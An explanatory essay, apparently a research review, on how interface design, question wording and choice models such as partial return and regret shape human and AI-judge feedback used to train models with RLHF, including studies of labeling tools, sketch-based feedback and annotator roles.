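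To compare the models fairly with people, Reiter and colleagues left out the versions that asked for confidence. Across the remaining versions, the models' rate of offensive language labels varied 1.4 times as much as people's, and their rate of hate speech labels varied 1.9 times as much, although the human and AI versions were not identical. Developers also can't predict the effects from tests on people. Asking about both labels together lowered the rate of offensive language labels by 6 points for people but raised it by about 3 points for the models. Batching raised the rate of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four.

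Reiter and colleagues kept the wording fixed and did not train anything on the labels. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) varied the wording on ten questions, using two small OpenAI models as judges. An equivalent rewording changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases, but this was a stress test because the competing answers were deliberately close in quality. Answer order may matter less. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that the option listed first had an average advantage of about two points, although order shifted the answers of one model, GPT-5 mini, by up to 23 points.

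AI judges also evaluate answers differently when comparing them than when scoring each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers, rewrote the losing one in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, and had four open models judge again. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when the models compared the answers, but only 9% of the time when they scored them separately. Some rewritten answers may really have been better. In another test, however, the judges had to assess only how well the answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers followed them equally well. The models called a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons, but gave identical scores 85–93% of the time.

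This is more consistent with the painting experiment than it may seem. Putting two things side by side makes small differences easier to see, which helps when the developer cares about the difference and hurts when the difference is only style. Scores that rarely change are hard to sway with style, but they may also fail to reflect real improvements.

A developer can cheaply run an AI judge through a dozen versions of a task, whereas each new version for people requires new annotators.

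### What randomizing and averaging cancel

A developer might try to correct for these effects by randomizing the order of response options, collecting some answers in each format and taking the average. Survey researchers have long randomized this order, and *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) recommends the same for AI annotators.

Randomizing which response appears on the left mostly corrects for the effect of position. Suppose response A has a true lead of 1.1 and the response on the left gains another 1. People then choose A 89% of the time when it is on the left and 52% when it is on the right. With random placement, the average is 71%, which implies a lead of 0.88. The order no longer favors either response, but it still makes the preference look weaker than it is. A developer who records the position can correct for that too.

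Random order is less effective against the influence of earlier items. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so this influence could look like disagreement between annotators. With only three judgments per item, much of it would remain in the average. The mix of items matters too, because in a batch of mostly vicious tweets, a mild one will usually follow vicious ones however the batch is shuffled.

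Randomizing order does not remove the effects of wording, a missing "equal" button or a shortcut that saves a click, because these push everyone who sees the screen in the same direction. Tripathi and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders, and style still changed a third of the verdicts. Averaging over formats dilutes such effects, but the result depends on which formats the developer included. The five hate speech rates average 30%, and nothing in the data suggests that 30% is more correct than 27% or 33%.

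Averaging results from different question formats can also hide the fact that people apply different standards in each. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, workers who compared two answers favored one for being dense, while workers who scored it alone marked it down for the same reason. (The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, so the direction is uncertain.) The average would make that answer look mediocre, which neither group thought. It may be better to choose the format that most resembles how people will use the system. Someone who asks an assistant for help, for example, usually sees only one answer.

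Reiter and colleagues recommend labeling the same items under at least two reasonable designs and reporting how much the results differ. Two designs can show that a result depends on the design, but not how much it could change under others. Comparisons between groups or over time are safer if everyone sees the same screen, provided that the screen affects each group in the same way.

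## Interfaces that let people say more

Most labeling screens accept only a choice, a score or a label. People who want to say something else may use the available button anyway, and the training algorithm will misinterpret their input. Robotics researchers ran into this problem about a decade before the Atari experiment, when they let people train a simulated robot with a reward button.

### A reward button that people used for guidance

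Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a robot in a video game, to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Players used the mouse to send messages between −1 and +1, which the instructions described as feedback, and could click on an object to show that a message was about it. They had no way to tell Sophie what to do.

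Many players used object messages as hints instead. Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf. Leaving these objects there does nothing for the cake, so the players must have been telling the robot to pick them up. Eight players aimed less than half of their object messages at the object the robot had last used.

The robot's algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a score for each action in each situation. After an action, it updates the score:

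new score = old score + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best score available next − old score)

Suppose all scores start at zero and the robot has just put down the bowl. A player who wants it to pick the bowl up again sends +1, which raises the score for putting the bowl down to 0.3. The robot is now more likely to put the bowl down the next time it is in that situation, and it has learned nothing about picking it up.

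Players also praised the robot more than they criticized it, with 69.8% of their messages positive on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly. Several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suspect that some players stopped criticizing the robot because it didn't visibly react.

The interface let players click on objects, but these clicks had no effect on the robot's learning because the algorithm treated every message as a judgment of the whole situation. Many players noticed that the clicks didn't seem to work and stopped using them.

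Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the robot so that people could guide its next action, and in a second user study it learned significantly better on several measures. The MIT Media Lab's project page, *Sophie's Kitchen*, also recommends that a robot show what it is about to do, for example by looking at an object, so that people know when to step in. According to *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers*, people used the evaluation channel less for encouragement once they had a separate button for it. The same paper notes a drawback of guidance: robots develop more focused but less diverse skills.

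This is a model case of human-centered design applied to a learning algorithm. The researchers watched what people tried to do, changed the learner to suit them and tested it again. The instructions had already told players how to use the button, so clearer instructions might not have helped much. The game had a known goal, so the researchers could check whether the robot had learned to bake a cake, but a developer who wants more helpful responses has no such check.

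People may also teach better by suggesting actions than by evaluating them. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people who suggested the next action gave more accurate advice than people who evaluated the last one. They also gave more advice and were willing to continue for longer.

### Expressiveness and effort

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and classified feedback along nine dimensions. An ordinary comparison of two responses occupies a small corner of this space:

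| Dimension | Options | Ordinary comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, or none | Evaluate |
| Expression | Explicit or implicit | Explicit |
| Engagement | Volunteered or requested | Requested |
| Relation to other outputs | Absolute or relative | Relative |
| Content | A particular output, a feature, or the context of the feedback | A particular output |
| Target | Something observed or something imagined | Observed |
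| Span of behavior | A step, a segment, an episode, or behavior overall | Usually the whole response |
| Number of possible answers | Two, several, or infinitely many | Two |
| Sources | This feedback alone or mixed with others | Often alone |

Metz and colleagues call feedback expressive when it lets people communicate what they intend. By that definition, the reward button was a poor way for players to guide the robot. They also consider ease, which depends on how much time and mental effort the feedback takes. Expressiveness and ease often conflict. A click is quick, but a correction requires the person to imagine something better and then produce it.

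Metz and colleagues hypothesize that people will find instructions and descriptions more expressive than evaluations, especially if those people are experts or the system is still unskilled. For a clearly defined task, such as putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, they think simple feedback may be the right choice.

Their list of seven qualities also includes informativeness, which is how much the feedback reveals about how to update the model and is distinct from expressiveness. A person may like having a comment box, but if the training process doesn't use the comments, the model learns no more than it would from a click.

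### Helping people compare robot movements

Interfaces can improve comparisons by helping people see what they are comparing. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) first had 12 people compare pairs of videos in which a robot arm moved a can from one table to another. Participants had trouble deciding what mattered and sometimes missed details; one didn't notice the can bump into the table. Another called the work "incredibly tedious".

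The team then built a labeling tool, FARPLS, with buttons that jump to key moments, such as a collision or the point where the robot releases the can. A chart shows how unusual a movement's speed, path length, or other features are. The tool starts with pairs of movements that differ widely, so that people can work out their criteria, and later moves to harder pairs. It occasionally repeats a pair, then praises a consistent answer or suggests a break after an inconsistent one.

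In the main experiment, 42 people each labeled 105 different pairs, half with FARPLS and half with two plain videos. Ten pairs came up twice.

| Measure | Plain videos | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |
| Total labeling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| "Boring" (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| "Rewarding" (1 to 7) | 3.48 | 4.71 |
| Mental challenge (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |

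All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. FARPLS made people more consistent and the work less dull, without making it feel harder. But people still answered by choosing between two videos, so the tool did more to help them examine the videos than to help them express their preferences in more detail. Lyu and colleagues did not measure whether a robot trained on the labels behaved better.

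The gain in consistency also has several possible causes. The charts may have helped people recognize what they cared about. They may also have drawn attention to the same detail each time a pair appeared, which would produce the same answer whether or not the detail mattered. The messages after repeated pairs, which the plain version lacked, could also have made people more careful.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people compare groups of short clips of a robot's movements instead of single clips. The tool sorts the clips into clusters and displays them all in a circular chart. The user picks two groups, moves clips between them if necessary, and marks the better group. If the larger group has eight clips, the software turns that one judgment into eight comparisons for training.

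The headline result is a 69% improvement in the trained robots' performance across six simulated tasks, from hopping to reaching for a target. A program stood in for the human rater in this test, using each task's true reward with some noise added. The 69% appears to be a difference of 0.69 on a normalized scale, where the middle half of results spans one unit, rather than a 69% increase in reward. The paper reports gains of 41.3% from groups chosen by the algorithm and a further 28.04% from groups chosen by the rater, which add up to exactly 69.34%.

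The program that compared groups also had an advantage over a person. It looked up the groups' true average rewards and selected an even spread from bad to good, which a person would have to do by eye. It produced 690 comparisons on average, against 400 for the program that judged single pairs. When Kompatscher and colleagues limited both programs to the same number of comparisons, the group program averaged 0.92 on the normalized scale and the single-pair program 0.58, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Under the same limit, groups chosen by the algorithm did worse than single pairs. If the tool helps, it may be because the rater decides what to compare.

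In a separate evaluation, human experts produced 86.7% more comparisons with the tool than with single pairs. This is evidence that they supplied more data, though some of the increase probably comes from the software turning one judgment into several comparisons. The researchers also used the tool to collect 1,032 comparisons in 34 minutes and teach a simulated hopping robot a double backflip. This shows that the feedback can work for a goal without a known reward, but they didn't train a second robot on single pairs to see how the two methods differ.

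### Marking what is wrong

A person who dislikes one sentence in a long response can't say so by choosing between two responses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) let annotators highlight passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons from a list. Llama-3.1-8B, the small language model that had written the responses, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a new comparison, in which the revised version counted as better than the one before it.

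Annotators spent 455 seconds on each pair of responses when they marked the passages they disliked, compared with 419 seconds when they only chose the better response. In that 9% of extra time, they marked nearly five passages per response, so each pair yielded about ten comparisons instead of one. Agreement about which response was better was moderate, but agreement about exact passages was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that annotators had left out faults they would have accepted if somebody had pointed them out. This is plausible, but nobody asked the annotators about those faults.

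The team also compared the quality of the trained models. Four people judged 263 pairs of responses from seven versions of the model, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, as used in chess. The model trained on stepwise rewrites scored 1634 and the one trained on ordinary choices scored 1465. This means judges would prefer the first model's response about 73% of the time, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 81%. The model trained on rewrites still scored 1620 when the researchers used only as many rewrites as there were ordinary choices, so the number of comparisons doesn't explain the gap.

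The annotators' contribution is less clear. CH-Wang and colleagues showed that the whole procedure beat ordinary choices for one small model, but they didn't test whether a language model would improve its responses by revising them without any highlights. Some or all of the gain could therefore have come from the rewriting rather than from people's feedback.

In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of feedback by asking 21 professional designers to improve web pages that a language model had generated. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each kind: choosing the better of two pages, writing comments, sketching boxes or points on a page with a comment attached to each, and editing the page in design software. A language model then revised the pages to follow the comments and sketches, and the researchers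 counted each revised page as better than the original.

The researchers then showed the resulting pairs to six members of their own team, who picked the better page without knowing which one the designer's feedback favored.

| Task | Items collected | Average time per item | Team agreed with the designers' feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% |
| Commenting | 152 | 87 seconds | 57.3% |
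| Sketching | 181 | 73 seconds | 63.6% |
| Editing | 64 | 207 seconds | 76.1% |

Sketching was faster and more reliable than commenting, and it let designers express more with less effort. They could point to a problem instead of describing where it was, and their comments were half as long.

The agreement figures don't prove that edits express a designer's preferences more accurately than choices do. Software had already removed the worst pages, so designers often chose between two similar ones. A page and its corrected version should be easier to tell apart. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons to be the most consistent kind of feedback. These results don't contradict that, because they meant consistency in one person's repeated answers, while Wu and colleagues measured agreement between different people.

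The trained models provide stronger evidence. Designers spent equal time on each task, so the comparison accounts for how long each kind of feedback takes to give. In 405 blind judgments by the same six researchers, the model trained on 181 sketches ranked first, and the one trained on edits also beat the original. Models trained on comments or choices were no better than the original or slightly worse, even though there were nearly six times as many choices as sketches. Training on the sketches later improved two other models, one of which then ranked above OpenAI's GPT-5.

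Wu and colleagues used the 181 sketches to fine-tune a reward model that could already rate web pages. They adjusted only its last layer and mixed in pairs that the existing model had labeled. The judges belonged to the research team and saw only screenshots. They could tell whether a checkout page looked well designed, but they did not test whether shoppers could find the total, as a usability test would.

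### Experts, cost and attention

Tools that ask for corrections suit people who know how to make them. A designer can move the total to a better place, while a shopper who couldn't find it may know only that something went wrong. A developer who collects only sketches and edits misses the shopper's experience. Metz and colleagues recommend instructions and descriptions for tasks that need rare expertise, and simpler, cheaper feedback for tasks that most people can judge. But elaborate tools don't always favor experts. FARPLS users rated their familiarity with robotics at about 2 out of 5, and the tool's key moments and charts may partly make up for what such users don't know.

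Richer feedback usually costs more per judgment, so interfaces should be compared by how much a developer learns for the same money. Sketches took six times as long as choices but still produced a better model in the same total time. Highlighting added only 9% to the cost, largely because annotators already had to read a difficult question, a source document and two long responses. For a short reply that takes ten seconds to read, marking passages and ticking reasons could easily double the cost.

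People took 39% longer with FARPLS, so in the time they labeled 100 pairs, the other group could have labeled 139. If we ignore ties and assume that everyone had a real preference but sometimes slipped, the 89% consistency with FARPLS implies slips in about 6% of answers, and the other group's 79% implies about 12%. For the same labeling time, the developer could have about 94 correct labels and 6 wrong ones with FARPLS, or 122 correct and 17 wrong without it. It isn't obvious which set would train the better robot.

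The hardest objection to answer is that tools steer people toward whatever they highlight. A button that jumps to a collision may reveal something the person would have cared about anyway, but a chart of path length may make path length seem important just because it is charted. Lyu and colleagues chose the features from their interviews, which reduces the risk, but their tool emphasizes whichever feature is statistically most unusual in a pair. Users said the extra information wasn't distracting, though people are often unaware of what has influenced them. To keep users from simply agreeing with the reward model, Kompatscher and colleagues left its predicted scores off their chart.

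A developer can test for steering by leaving the highlights out of the final evaluation. Lyu and colleagues, for example, could train one robot on each group's labels, then show new people videos of the robots without highlights and ask which robot they prefer.

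## Assumptions about how people choose

When a person chooses between two clips, the training algorithm receives only a click, however well the screen displays the clips. To learn what the person values, the algorithm needs an assumption about how those values led to the click. This assumption is a choice model, though most papers on the subject call it a "preference model". The Bradley–Terry formula is only part of a choice model. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the person picks one clip over the other, but developers still have to decide what the scores measure.

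This matters most when people judge part of a task. In the Atari experiment, for example, each clip ended before the game did, so a person might judge it by what happened in the clip or by how the game seemed likely to continue.

### Partial return and regret

Most research since the Atari experiment assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible play:

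partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

Here r₁ to rₙ are the rewards for each step, and V is the highest total that a player could still collect from that point on. Regret is zero if every move was the best one available, and positive otherwise. The two choice models put these quantities into the same function σ:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(partial return of A − partial return of B)

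P(A chosen over B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

This formula for regret applies when the result of every move is certain. When chance plays a part, Knox and colleagues compare each move's expected result with that of the best available move, so that luck doesn't affect the regret.

Suppose a van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching a goal 10 moves away, which ends the game. It can take each coin only once. The best possible total is 50 − 10 = 40. In clip A, the van makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In clip B, it makes three moves toward the goal.

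| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best total still available | 50 − 13 = 37 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
| Regret | 40 − (−1 + 37) = 4 | 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0 |

Under partial return, A leads by 2, so people should choose A with probability σ(2), or about 0.88. Under regret, B leads by 4, so people should choose B with probability σ(4), or about 0.98.

A learning algorithm has to work in the other direction, inferring the person's values from their choice. Suppose it is given everything about the game except the value of a coin, and the person clicks B. Under partial return, the only relevant difference between the clips is that A has two coins, so the click is evidence that coins are bad. Under regret, clip A gains two coins but leaves the van six moves further from the goal than clip B, so the click is only evidence that a coin is worth less than three moves. If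 the developer assumes partial return, the van may learn to avoid coins even though the person likes them.

Knox and colleagues give a more alarming example. In one clip, a car speeds toward a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In another, a car escapes the wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no damage. Partial return can also favor buying a lottery ticket if the clip happens to show a win.

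### Which model fits people better

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game like the one in the example, except that coins stay in place and hitting a sheep scores −50 and ends the game. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average penalty, calculated as for a reward model, was 0.57 under regret, 0.62 under partial return and 0.69 for pure guessing. These penalties correspond to probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

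When the researchers trained the van on small sets of these choices, it learned to play nearly perfectly more often under regret than under partial return. With large sets, it always did under both models. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data solely to help partial return, and without those data, the van did worse under partial return than if it had moved at random.

The reason is that comparisons of equally long clips can't show whether the reward for a move is positive or negative. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, both three-step clips gain 6, and the predicted choices stay the same. But the reward for each move changes from −1 to +1, so the van gets the most reward by driving around forever. To rule this out, the algorithm needs pairs in which one clip reaches the end of the game early.

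The regret model assumes more skill, because people have to recognize good play. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less plausible when annotators lack expertise. The model also takes more computation, because the algorithm has to estimate the best possible play for every set of rewards it considers.

The wrong choice model doesn't always ruin the result. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) study what happens when people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm then learns how much worse each move is than the best one, and uses this as the reward. If it learns this perfectly, the van still chooses the best moves, because they score zero and all others score less. Errors in what it learns can cause problems. For example, the van may keep circling if a route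 that leads back to its starting point gets a positive total. Knox and colleagues find that the mismatch does little harm once one such problem is addressed. They think this helps explain why methods that assume partial return work so well in practice.

For language models, the distinction has mattered less so far. When people compare two complete responses to the same prompt and nothing follows, partial return and regret predict the same choices. They can differ when people judge part of a conversation or an unfinished chain of reasoning. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the model could have done instead. They report consistent gains from a regret-based training method on mathematical reasoning and on datasets of human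 preferences. These gains are good evidence for the method but weaker evidence about how people choose, because an inaccurate model of people can still be useful for training.

Regret may also assume too much about the AI, because it compares the AI's choices with the best possible ones. For example, a short road along a cliff is the best route for a perfect driver but a dangerous one for a car that sometimes swerves. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the best possible choices with whatever the person believes the AI will do. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret. This model assumes only that people understand the behavior they are judging.

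### Changing how people answer

Knox and colleagues suggested in 2022 that designers could nudge people toward a particular choice model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game.

- **Displaying the quantity.** Beside each clip, 39 people saw its partial return and 43 saw its regret, while 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers.
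- **Training people.** Ten people learned to calculate partial return and ten learned to calculate regret. They practiced choosing by it and received feedback. Ten others had no such training.
- **Changing the question.** The researchers asked nine people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, and nine "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret. Nine others answered "Which path do you prefer?"

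They also repeated the training experiment with people who learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged clips from a space game with different rewards. The table shows how often people chose the clip that the target model favored, and whether the rewards the algorithm learned from those choices led to near-perfect play more often.

| Method | Target model | Without it | With it | Learned rewards |
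|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
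| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

Displaying the quantity worked for both models, but it is only a proof of concept. Calculating the numbers requires the true rewards, and a developer who knew them wouldn't need to ask people.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in partial return, which changed their choices as intended, but the algorithm still learned poor rewards from those choices. Most of the clips showed random moves and too few ended early, so the algorithm again had trouble determining whether moves lost or gained reward. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial choices between clips that reached the goal early and clips that didn't. This suggests that the poor results came at least partly from combining this choice model with these clips.

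Training in regret did not carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning both the rule and a second game tired people out. But people trained in regret rated the difficulty of focusing at only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), compared with 1.2 in the partial return group. A simpler explanation is that regret is hard to calculate. People trained in it rated their ability to calculate it at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 in the partial return group. People without training also already agreed with regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

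Changing the question takes the least effort of the methods, but it had a significant effect only for partial return. In a follow-up with ten people per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. They tried one question to encourage regret and another, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make people consider where the van ended up. Neither significantly shifted choices in the intended direction, but the second significantly shifted them toward regret.

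All of these experiments except the first were small. Their significance tests treat each choice as independent, although about 500 choices came from only ten people, so the results are less certain than they appear. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a significance test, which may be why the rewards seemed to improve in the new game even though training in regret had not changed people's choices.

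The training experiment also changed the question along with the training. People without training answered "Which path do you prefer?", but those who had learned partial return had to say which path had "the highest score so far". Some of the effect may therefore have come from the wording of the question.

### Whether people's values stay the same

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their values but not the values themselves. Their study can't establish this, because the researchers supplied the values. They taught everyone that a coin was worth 1 and the goal 50, and afterward tested whether people had understood. This test and a check for people who preferred hitting a sheep together excluded 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment. Participants had no personal view beforehand of what a coin in a delivery game was worth, so the training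 had little to change.

The researchers address a different concern, that their methods might simply have taught people the rewards better. If so, one group's choices should have fit both models best, but in the main experiments each group's choices fit its own target best. This is evidence that people learned a way of choosing, but not about what would happen to values they already held.

The claim may be trivially true for the people whom the researchers trained in partial return. A person can say which path has the highest score so far without preferring that path. The question does not change the person's values because it is no longer about them.

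Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. People in the partial return group seem to have followed the rule without being fully convinced by it, which fits the claim that their underlying views survived. This is hardly reassuring for a developer, because the training data would contain judgments that the annotators partly reject. The agreement with regret is harder to interpret because nobody asked people for their views beforehand. They may have thought that way from the start, or the 12 practice choices with feedback may have persuaded them.

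Outside a game, it may not be possible to separate people's values from how they express them. If people construct a preference while answering, a new question may change that preference. Without a taught reward to check the answers against, a developer can't tell whether an annotator is applying the same values to a different question or now cares about something else.

Researchers could test this by asking people to choose between complete outcomes, described in neutral words, before the training and again some weeks later. If the training only changed how people answer questions about clips, these choices should stay about the same.

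Dandekar and colleagues ran a study in which people did use their own judgment. They showed people 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car, each pair with a faster and a more cautious version of the same legal drive. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. After attention checks, the analysis covered 46 people per group and included only the answers they were extremely confident in. People who had seen the crash favored caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

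Dandekar and colleagues conclude that the videos changed what people believed about the car. People wrote comments on the skills the car needed, and these support that conclusion. But a crash may also make people care more about safety, at least for a while, and the study can't separate the two effects.

They do offer a way to distinguish informing people from manipulating them. Showing annotators a representative sample of the AI's actual behavior corrects their beliefs, while hiding its failures steers them toward answers somebody wants. A developer can apply this standard without knowing anyone's values, but it doesn't help much with training in partial return, which teaches people a rule for choosing instead of facts about the AI.

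### Fitting the algorithm to people

The robotics researchers who watched people teach Sophie to bake a cake changed the robot to suit its teachers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues change the teachers. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, make the case for adapting the algorithm. Their title refers to the common assumption, which partial return and regret share, that people choose the better option with some random noise. They argue that choice models should instead be:

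- personal, because an expert can judge situations that a novice can't;
- contextual, because a doctor may evaluate an AI's information more carefully than somebody using a phone assistant;
- dynamic, because people learn, get tired and lose motivation.

Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, which shows why a fixed model may fail. But Lindner and El-Assady offer 18 research questions rather than a working model, and they concede that more realistic models will probably make learning harder.

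In the van example, if a person picks clip A, the algorithm could conclude either that the person looks ahead and loves coins, or that the person likes coins only a little and ignores what comes after the clip. The more ways of choosing a model allows, the more sets of values can explain the same clicks. Teaching everyone to answer in one known way would reduce this ambiguity. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that no model will perfectly predict how real people choose. They argue that even with a perfect model, a developer might want people to choose in a way that requires less data or computation.

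Both sides have a point, but their own results favor starting with the algorithm. In all four experiments in the table, the choices of people who hadn't been influenced matched the regret model more often than the partial return model, so a developer who assumes regret has less to change. Pushing people toward partial return works against their inclinations, and that model can't always recover the goal.

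Some instruction is unavoidable, because annotators who read "helpful" in three different ways need to know which meaning the developer intends. It seems reasonable to tell them whether to judge a clip by what happened in it or by the quality of the decisions, as long as they still decide what counts as good. The training in the delivery game went further by giving people a formula and telling them when their choices were wrong.

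A developer can sometimes avoid the issue by showing complete attempts instead of clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with simulated judgments. If both attempts begin and end in the same situation and each move has only one possible result, partial return and regret predict the same choice. But complete attempts take real annotators longer to watch, and a single click on a long attempt reveals little about which part was good.

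Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate sets of answers for different choice models. Answers based on partial return would show that people prefer winning a lottery to losing it, while answers based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. An algorithm could learn from both, as long as the developer records which question each person answered.

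## What annotators are asked to judge

A developer who shows people an assistant's responses may want to know what those people prefer, what a set of guidelines requires, or what an AI should do for everyone who uses it. The screen can look the same in all three cases, with two responses and a button for choosing the better one.

Suppose a user asks, "How do I convince my friend that atheism is the way to go?" Response A lists the strongest arguments for atheism. Response B presents the case for belief alongside the case against it. Response C gives no arguments and suggests asking the friend what they believe and why. One careful annotator could choose a different response for each question:

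- What do you prefer? The annotator is an atheist who likes direct answers, and picks A.
- What do these guidelines require? The developer's guidelines call for balance on controversial subjects, so the annotator picks B.
- What should an AI do for everyone? The annotator thinks that a system used by millions of people shouldn't argue for or against any religion, and picks C.

Another careful annotator might choose A for the third question because they think an assistant should help all users argue for their own views. If the developer asks only which response is "better", each annotator has to guess which question the developer means. Annotators can also read "helpful" in different ways.

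Guidelines can also require answers that annotators would never give if asked for their own opinion. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) instructs raters to score helpfulness from 0 to 3 and to disregard safety concerns and moral responsibility. A rater could therefore give full marks to a response that they think no AI should produce. This makes sense if the developer collects safety judgments separately, but the helpfulness score alone doesn't show what the rater wants from an AI.

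### Three roles for annotators

The developer also has to decide how to use annotators' answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for annotators.

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide, answering as they think the designers would. Under evidence, they provide independent information about some fact, such as whether a medication dosage is correct or what a community finds offensive. Under authority, they have some right to settle how the system behaves because of who they are, whether or not they are likely to be correct. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". Only a group can have this right, and it has to be a random or representative selection of the population. The developer probably also has to consent to its authority.

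These roles have different consequences for recruiting, checking and overruling annotators:

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check their answers | If the designers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' answers and with one another | Overrule the annotators |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Compare them with one another | Weigh the answers against other evidence |
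| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't expect agreement | Keep the answers, since the designers' own views aren't the subject |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Don't expect agreement | Accept the result, within limits |

The roles don't correspond neatly to the three questions. Asking what the guidelines require usually implies extension. Asking people what they prefer can provide evidence about public taste, but Coyne argues that it can also let them exercise authority. Asking what an AI should do for everyone gives annotators authority only if the developer has agreed to act on their answers; otherwise, it only collects their opinions.

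OpenAI's InstructGPT is a clear case of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also preferred applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Coyne classes Anthropic's early work on RLHF as a case of evidence, because the company let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement.

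Coyne's examples of authority are less convincing. One is jury learning, in which the person building a classifier chooses which groups of annotators determine its output and in what proportions. This gives minority groups more influence, but a jury that the builder selects doesn't meet Coyne's own condition of random or representative selection.

Mixing roles can defeat the purpose of each. If a developer recruits a representative sample and then removes everyone who disagrees with its staff, the remaining annotators no longer represent the public. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left open whether to apply the company's idea of harm, the community's or their own. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree, but doesn't test this. More seriously,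 a company that credits its annotators with independence they never had can appear to share responsibility for harmful outputs with experts or the public while keeping control itself.

Coyne recommends assigning a role to each kind of judgment. Designers can extend their own taste in matters of tone, consult knowledgeable people about dosages, and use community standards for offensiveness. Annotators with authority should judge politically controversial questions, such as whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer.

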